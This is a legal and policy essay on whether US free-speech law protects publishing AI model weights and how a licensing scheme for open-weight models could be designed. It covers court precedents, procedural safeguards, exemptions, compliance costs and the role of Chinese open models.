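In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), he first had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it, and Bernstein sued.

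The case depended partly on the difference between source code, which programmers write in a language people can read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the trial judge held that Bernstein's paper and source code were speech, and suggested that object code was too. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose protection just because it also runs on a computer.

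That opinion has no legal force, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Other courts have still cited it widely. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about exporting encryption, a second appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But a developer can lose even after proving that its code is speech. In 2001, a third court agreed that the First Amendment covers a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

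### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights are much closer to object code than to source code. People do not explain ideas to one another by exchanging billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot understand the numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein does not think weights count as speech just because people can learn about a model from them. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that this does not make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that weights are mainly functional and that distributing them is conduct.

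Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, bases his argument on the training text instead. A language model encodes a vast collection of human speech, and its developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He also points out that people can't read the raw data of a digital photograph or a compact disc any more than they can read model weights.

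The last point seriously weakens the argument from unreadability, but a model also differs from a disc in another way. A disc plays the recording its maker chose, while a language model can give answers that its developer never thought of and might reject. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, relies heavily on this difference. Paradis accepts that models generally don't convey a particular idea as a sentence does, but replies that the Supreme Court has never required that.

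The Lawfare article says courts would rightly strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government, an extreme case on which both sides would probably agree. A law against publishing models that help people make pathogens would restrict the same kind of file for a very different reason. The purpose of a restriction may therefore matter as much as the general legal status of weights.

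Rozenshtein's argument is weaker when applied to people who need the weights. He accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But he says most people use models through a company's service. That is true of chatbot users, but researchers who study a model's internals cannot do their work that way. He was replying to a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which told NTIA that export controls on publishing weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) went further, arguing that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models.

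A university that publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding would have a better case than a company that gives away a general-purpose assistant. The university could show that other researchers examine the weights to check a scientific claim, which is much closer to what Bernstein was doing with Snuffle.

### Papers, code and weights

No one disputes that an academic paper is speech. An official who delayed a paper explaining how a model was trained would be repeating what the State Department did to Bernstein. A licensing law would therefore be safer from a constitutional challenge if it let the developer publish the paper immediately and delayed only the release of the weights.

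The experts disagree about whether the First Amendment is more likely to protect a model's algorithms or its weights. Mark (2025) thinks it probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which Mark regards as instructions to a machine. Paradis thinks the weights are more likely to be protected, because he sees them as data that represent speech. He regards most algorithms as instructions for doing something, and courts have long let governments restrict instructions for making illegal drugs or evading tax. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised Mark's project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. The institute describes the paper as a starting point rather than the final word, and says the subject is outside its team's expertise.

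Even Paradis limits his claim to language models. He assumes that a model trained on data such as protein structures has whatever protection scientific data have. Specialised biology models, which a regulator might well consider the most dangerous, would therefore have a weaker claim to protection than chatbots.

### How hard the government's case would be

If a court decided that weights were speech, it would next decide how strictly to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on speech must be no greater than necessary. If weights were not speech and nobody's right to use the model was at stake, almost any reasonable safety rule would pass.

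A ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny, because it would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A licence that officials could refuse only for a model that gives real help with mass-casualty weapons would be much better tailored. But officials would have to read the model's answers to judge whether it gives such help, and a court might say that they were regulating the content of speech, which normally triggers strict scrutiny.

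Mark thinks such a licence could survive even then. He relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that the ban covered only support given in coordination with those groups, whereas a developer who publishes weights offers them to everyone.

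An older case more closely resembles an open release. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the ban. The case suggests that a judge may accept a prior restraint if the danger is grave enough, and that the restraint loses its purpose once the information is out. A developer whose model only matched an open model already available could argue that refusing permission would protect nobody. Marginal risk could therefore matter in court even if the licensing statute did not mention it.

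The Lawfare article, written while California was considering SB 1047, argues that the bill would have passed intermediate scrutiny even though it would have prevented some open releases. The three scholars compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would uphold a safety test that no current model could pass, as long as it measured a real danger. But they would not defend a state that rejected applications without reading them or deliberately set an impossible standard.

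By that reasoning, a licence condition can be constitutional even if open-weight models can't meet it. But a requirement that developers be able to shut down every copy would be harder to justify than a test for dangerous abilities, because it would exclude every open-weight model above the threshold, including harmless ones.

### No known ruling on model weights

As of December 2026, no American court is known to have decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. The closest recent appeal concerned designs for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026, a federal appeals court confirmed that code can be protected speech but held that the company Defense Distributed had not presented enough facts to show that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A developer of open weights would probably also have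 to present facts showing that its weights are expressive.

Several AI cases in 2026 involved related issues but did not raise this question. Legion, a legal software company, sued over the June order because it had cut off the company's developers in Canada from Anthropic's models. Anthropic was not a party. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* describes a claim that the order was unlawful but mentions no free-speech argument. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

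Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling in August, but it protected the company's own statements, not its models. A judge found that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to punish it for saying that the military could not use its technology for mass surveillance of people in the United States, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). A narrower case was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

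Elon Musk's xAI had less success against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. That law compels developers to disclose information, whereas a licensing requirement would stop them from publishing weights without permission.

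### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any scheme for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. The practical case for this is strong, because a court might decide years after the law passed that weights are speech, and could then strike down a scheme that lacked those protections.

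Mark gives similar advice. He doubts that weights are speech, but he treats limits on open release as a prior restraint because they may also restrict protected algorithms and people's use of models to express themselves. He applies the same analysis to limits on access through a company's service, so in his view a licence to operate would need safeguards too.

The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinema owners to submit films to a board of censors. If the board refused a film, the owner could not show it without first proving in court that the board was wrong, however long that took. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme, holding that the censor must decide quickly and must go to court and prove its case to block a film, and that the court must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a permit arbitrarily.

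| Safeguard | What it would mean for a licence on weights | A proposal that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials publish the tests and the limit in advance | The June 2026 order uses a classified benchmark, though its review is voluntary |
| Short deadline | The developer may publish after a fixed period unless a court says otherwise | The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 gives officials no deadline for finishing tests |
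| Prompt judicial review | A judge rules within weeks | The 2024 Senate bill provides two further rounds of official review after a refusal |
| Burden on the government | Officials must prove that the model is too dangerous | The 2023 white paper expects developers to show that they meet the standards |

Clear standards would be hard to write, because researchers disagree on how to test a model that others can modify. Approving access gradually, which only a closed model allows, gives officials the broad discretion that the rule on clear standards is meant to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the government was to approve access "customer by customer" at first, according to a Guardian report that SAN quotes.

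In a 1971 case about customs officers who seized obscene photographs, the Supreme Court gave the officers 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 days to decide, or 74 days in all. The reviews and appeals in the 2024 Senate bill could take about 270 days, though a court might allow more time for testing a frontier model than for reviewing photographs.

A deadline is also riskier for the government when the model is open, because if officials miss it, the developer can publish, and no later ruling can recall the copies. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint to keep things as they are while a judge considers the case, so officials could ask the court to delay publication. They would need their evidence ready early and might have to show a judge classified material about weapons.

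The burden of proof could matter most to open developers, because current tests often cannot show whether a model near the frontier is dangerous. A legislature could ordinarily decide who bears the burden, but if weights were speech, the Constitution might determine this instead. Anthropic's draft bill already puts the burden on the government by requiring officials to persuade a judge before halting a model.

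Some permit schemes need fewer safeguards than others. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for large events in city parks, the Supreme Court did not require the city to go to court when it refused a permit, because the rules did not depend on what people said at the events. The city still needed adequate standards and had to allow court review, and its rules gave officials 28 days to decide. A licence that only checked how well a developer guarded its weights before publication might qualify for this lighter treatment, but one that depended on what the model could explain about viruses probably would not.

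## Proposed exemptions and who would still publish open models

American courts have not decided whether publishing weights is protected speech, so open developers cannot count on the Constitution to keep their releases lawful. A legislature could protect them in the licensing statute in at least six ways besides exemptions by size and for universities. Each of these six leaves somebody out or can be abused.

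### Exempting openness itself

The simplest rule would exempt any model whose weights the developer publishes. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Framework did this for export licences, and the White House left open models out of its 2026 review. Such an exemption would protect everyone who publishes weights, from a student to Meta. It would not help a developer who shares weights only with selected researchers, although doing so is more cautious.

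The rule could also encourage reckless releases. If officials refused to let a company sell access to a dangerous model, the company could lawfully publish the weights, which nobody could then withdraw. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a similar incentive in the export rule, because countries that trained models on American-controlled chips could escape the controls on their weights by publishing them. China's draft export rules exclude technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes.

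A legislature could require a permissive copyright licence, as the European Union does, to keep companies from calling a restricted release open. But the Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. A larger share of Chinese models would therefore qualify unless American developers changed their terms.

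Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to publish open models, has asked for a narrower exemption that depends on a model's capabilities. Its representative made the request at a meeting on the White House framework, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Such an exemption would exclude dangerous models, but developers would have to test a model's capabilities to learn whether it qualified.

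### Waiting for closed models to go first

A delay rule would let a developer publish a model once closed models of equal capability had been available for a set time, during which defenders could use the closed models to prepare. The rule would protect developers who trail the leaders, as nearly all open developers do.

If an American licensing law with a delay rule had applied to GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 13 June 2026, the start date of the delay would have depended on which of AISI's two comparisons of hacking ability was used. The model roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, but on short security tasks it matched the best closed models of mid-February 2026.

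| Test used for the comparison | Closed equal available from | Six-month wait ends | Twelve-month wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | 24 November 2025 | 24 May 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Short security tasks | Mid-February 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | Mid-February 2027 |

Under a six-month wait, Z.AI's release would have been lawful by one test and two months too early by the other, so the statute or the regulator would have to choose the test in advance. Under a twelve-month wait, Z.AI would have had to hold GLM-5.2 back for another five to eight months. It released the stronger GLM-5.3 in August, so few people would have wanted the older model by the time Z.AI could publish it.

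The rule doesn't help a developer who gets ahead of the closed companies. Within a day of its announcement, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for coding web interfaces, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If the law required a closed equal in every ability, the clock for K3 might never have started. A sensible rule would compare only dangerous abilities, which don't include designing web pages.

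Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, which shows that a model may have customers before it goes on general sale, if it ever does. Companies could therefore manipulate the start of the waiting period. If the period began only at general sale, a company could hold back its open competitors indefinitely by serving only selected customers. If it began with the first customer, a company that wanted to publish weights could start it early by selling a closed version to one friendly buyer.

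A waiting period can also end before defenders have done anything with it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a related policy in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. The head start is worth something only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before capable attackers obtain an equivalent some other way. If both times are random with a constant rate, the probability of this is:

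P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which capable attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the wait in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), a six-month wait succeeds 52% of the time and a twelve-month wait 64%. If defenders need only three months, the six-month wait succeeds 74% of the time. On these assumptions, halving the time defenders take raises the success rate more than doubling the wait does.

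At the baseline rates in Commey's model, 39% of capable attackers would still lack a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. Nearly all casual criminals who have almost no other way to get the capability would still lack it. So a delay works best against amateurs, and it may hold up small defenders more than a foreign intelligence service. These rates are illustrative rather than measured, and Commey finds that each policy compared, from controlled access to immediate release with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

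### Tiers and fast tracks

Under tiered release, a model's assessed risk would determine how openly it is released, from free publication to downloads for approved researchers only. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach. They note that some of the ten most-downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others, which makes a single rule for all open-weight models look crude. Tse and colleagues describe two tools that might suit a middle tier: watermarks in the weights that identify a copy even after modification, and methods for inferring which base model a variant came from. These would help investigators trace a copy but would not stop anyone from using it.

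Tiers protect developers whose models are clearly low-risk and who can document it, but few document it now. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices it checked for, and most met none. If regulators placed undocumented models in the strictest tier by default, a small team could end up there for lack of evaluators, regardless of what its model could do.

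Officials could also abuse a tiered system by moving models into stricter tiers for reasons other than safety. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see China converging on a system in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay in the country. Keeping those models in the country would serve industrial policy at least as well as safety.

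A fast track would spare plainly harmless models the full licensing procedure. The Center for AI Policy's model bill included a short form that did this for narrow tools, but not for the general-purpose models that the dispute is usually about. A regulator could extend the fast track to any model that scores below one already published on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly, so testers would need to train the models themselves to see what they could do.

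China's proposed automatic licence would fast-track models for being open rather than harmless. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that a licence would still be legally required and that the government could later narrow or withdraw the fast track. A legislature could guard against this by writing the fast track into statute and treating an application as approved if officials do not object within, say, 14 days.

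### Public testing and the Manhattan Institute's exchange

Publicly funded testing would keep the testing requirement but relieve developers of its cost. It would mainly protect universities, non-profits and start-ups that could not carry out a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The American government already pays for some testing of open models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). The testing center could also accept applications from domestic developers to have their models tested before release.

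Free testing would not help a developer whose model failed, and it could create a queue. Whoever managed the queue could delay an unwelcome release without refusing it. Large companies might also use the public testers as free quality control, although a fee based on revenue would discourage that.

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed that Congress give leading American AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated open releases. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute says that American open releases are now one-off events that nobody can plan around. It concedes that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

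The exchange would give researchers, start-ups and others who use weights a steady supply of them. It would offer nothing to publishers of open models that don't need antitrust protection, such as the Allen Institute or a new company. Under a licensing law, it would work only if passing the independent evaluation also counted towards the licence. Competitors allowed to meet to discuss distillation could abuse the protection by also agreeing on how weak their open models should be. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the protection to information-sharing about threats and by defining "capable" in the statute, for instance as no more than a certain number of months behind each company's best model.

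### Who publishes now

Critics make two separate predictions about licensing, that only large incumbents would survive it and that their models would be closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September 2026. The table adds the two largest American publishers of open-weight models.

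| Developer | Open-weight model | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | Large listed company; in February 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Venture capital, including a reported $500 million round at the end of 2025 |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
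| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Founded and financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Sales of AI chips |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, small enough for a personal device | Advertising |

None of these frontier open developers is a volunteer project. They are smaller than OpenAI or Google but still rich, and several are established companies in other industries. A licence that was merely expensive would therefore exclude poorer developers, both open and closed, but some well-funded ones could still publish open models. A licence with conditions that published weights cannot meet would exclude even Alibaba and Nvidia. The prediction fits the second kind of licence much better than the first.

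A high threshold would also exempt most of these developers. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations as of October 2026. That is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in most American proposals.

### What compliance would cost

Published estimates of compliance costs are for other laws, so they give only a rough idea of what a frontier licence would cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act's high-risk rules, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that takes money from technology companies, put the cost for a small business with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that such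 figures assume the company does none of this work already.

Neither estimate includes the cost of a serious attempt to make a model dangerous. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, so $3 million is a plausible figure for a demanding test. The table compares these amounts with the costs of three training runs: $100 million, the minimum in California's SB 1047; $5.6 million, which DeepSeek reported for the final run of its V3 model; and about $11 million, which the Swiss Apertus run would have cost at $1.85 per GPU-hour.

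| Cost | Who estimated it | Large company ($100 million) | Start-up ($5.6 million) | Non-profit ($11 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system, about $390,000 | Study for the Commission | 0.4% | 7% | 4% |
| High-risk compliance, about $470,000 | Interested party | 0.5% | 8% | 4% |
| Worst-case test, $3 million | Assumption based on OpenAI's test | 3% | 54% | 27% |

The paperwork is affordable for all three, even on the interested party's figure. A demanding test would be a small expense for the large company, but it would cost the start-up more than half as much as its training run. Neither DeepSeek's nor Apertus's run reached 10²⁵ operations, so they would pay only if the threshold were lower than any discussed for licensing. The burden on small developers will grow if the threshold stays fixed while chips improve. When a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $22 million instead of $100 million,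 the same test will add about 14% to the cost of the run.

Waiting for a review may burden open developers more than testing does, because an open model can be out of date within months. A closed company also loses sales during a review, but it can still use the model internally or offer it to approved customers.

### Closing without a licence requirement

Companies also stop publishing open models for reasons unrelated to licensing. Meta published the Llama models for three years, then introduced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. No American law required a licence for either. Meta had earlier cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, as AI Frontiers reported, but it also had commercial reasons. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and a company that spends billions on training may want customers to pay for the result. Meta's release of the smaller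 Muse Glimmer in August suggests it still sees some value in openness, though not for its best model.

Baidu, a Chinese search company that had defended closed models, moved the other way and began publishing open ones in 2025. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) discusses the change. China's clearance rules for public AI services had been in force since 2023, so a new legal requirement cannot explain the switch. Competition from DeepSeek and Alibaba is a likelier reason.

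Developers usually give weights away to sell something else. Truth on the Market compares open models to Linux, a free operating system on which other companies built Android phones and cloud services. Free models likewise increase demand for chips, hosting and applications. An article in Lawfare describes a similar strategy in China's exports, with free weights helping Chinese suppliers enter foreign markets as subsidised telecoms equipment once did. Cheung and Wang add that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for, and help make up for a shortage of computing power.

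The Manhattan Institute says the leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models partly because they fear distillation. They would have that fear with or without licensing.

These motives help predict who would keep publishing under a licence that open developers could satisfy. Nvidia earns money when people buy chips to run free models, so a $3 million test probably would not stop it from releasing them. A company already unsure whether open models were profitable might stop over a much smaller expense, and could then blame the law for a decision it was close to making anyway.

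### When foreign developers keep publishing

A licence in one country applies to that country's developers first. If the United States required one and China did not, Americans could still use Chinese open models, as many already do. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the requests Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers compare models, so they probably use open ones more than most people do, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs the weights on their own machines.

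Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open models, since American models can cost 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Requiring licences only of American open developers would lead more companies to make similar choices. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries.

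Whether Americans could lawfully use the foreign models would depend on which activity the statute licensed:

- If it licensed only training or first release, it would leave American hosts and users alone. Amazon could go on serving Z.AI's models while an American competitor waited for permission to publish.
- If it covered making a model available in the United States, large hosts would have to remove unlicensed foreign models. People with suitable hardware could still download them elsewhere.
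- If it prohibited use, businesses would probably comply, but officials would have great difficulty finding a private copy.

Existing measures against Chinese AI mostly affect services. The Atlantic Council notes that Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data and that Australia barred its app from official devices, both because the app sends what users type to China. A model running on the user's own hardware sends nothing there. In the United States, the main emergency statute for economic sanctions exempts informational materials. According to Truth on the Market, that exemption would probably obstruct any attempt to ban a free model file, as it did when courts blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions, and limits on services and transactions would have a better chance in court.

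The American action against Anthropic in June showed on a small scale how foreign developers might respond. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it across borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Lawfare treats both as responses to American policy. The action may well have shaped the timing and the advertising, but Z.AI must have begun training its model much earlier. Saif Khan, a former American official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

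This displacement weakens the safety case for a purely national licence, though less so for a model well ahead of every foreign open one.

Foreign supply is also less secure than it looks. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026) describes China's draft export controls as a possible shift away from its long support for open models, and considers what this would mean for countries that want control over their own AI. In July, the Commerce Ministry discussed limits with Chinese companies that went as far as barring public release. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Qwen already face uncertainty about future releases. If Beijing imposed such limits while an American licence was holding back domestic releases, Rio could keep the model it has but might have no stronger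 open model to build the next one on.
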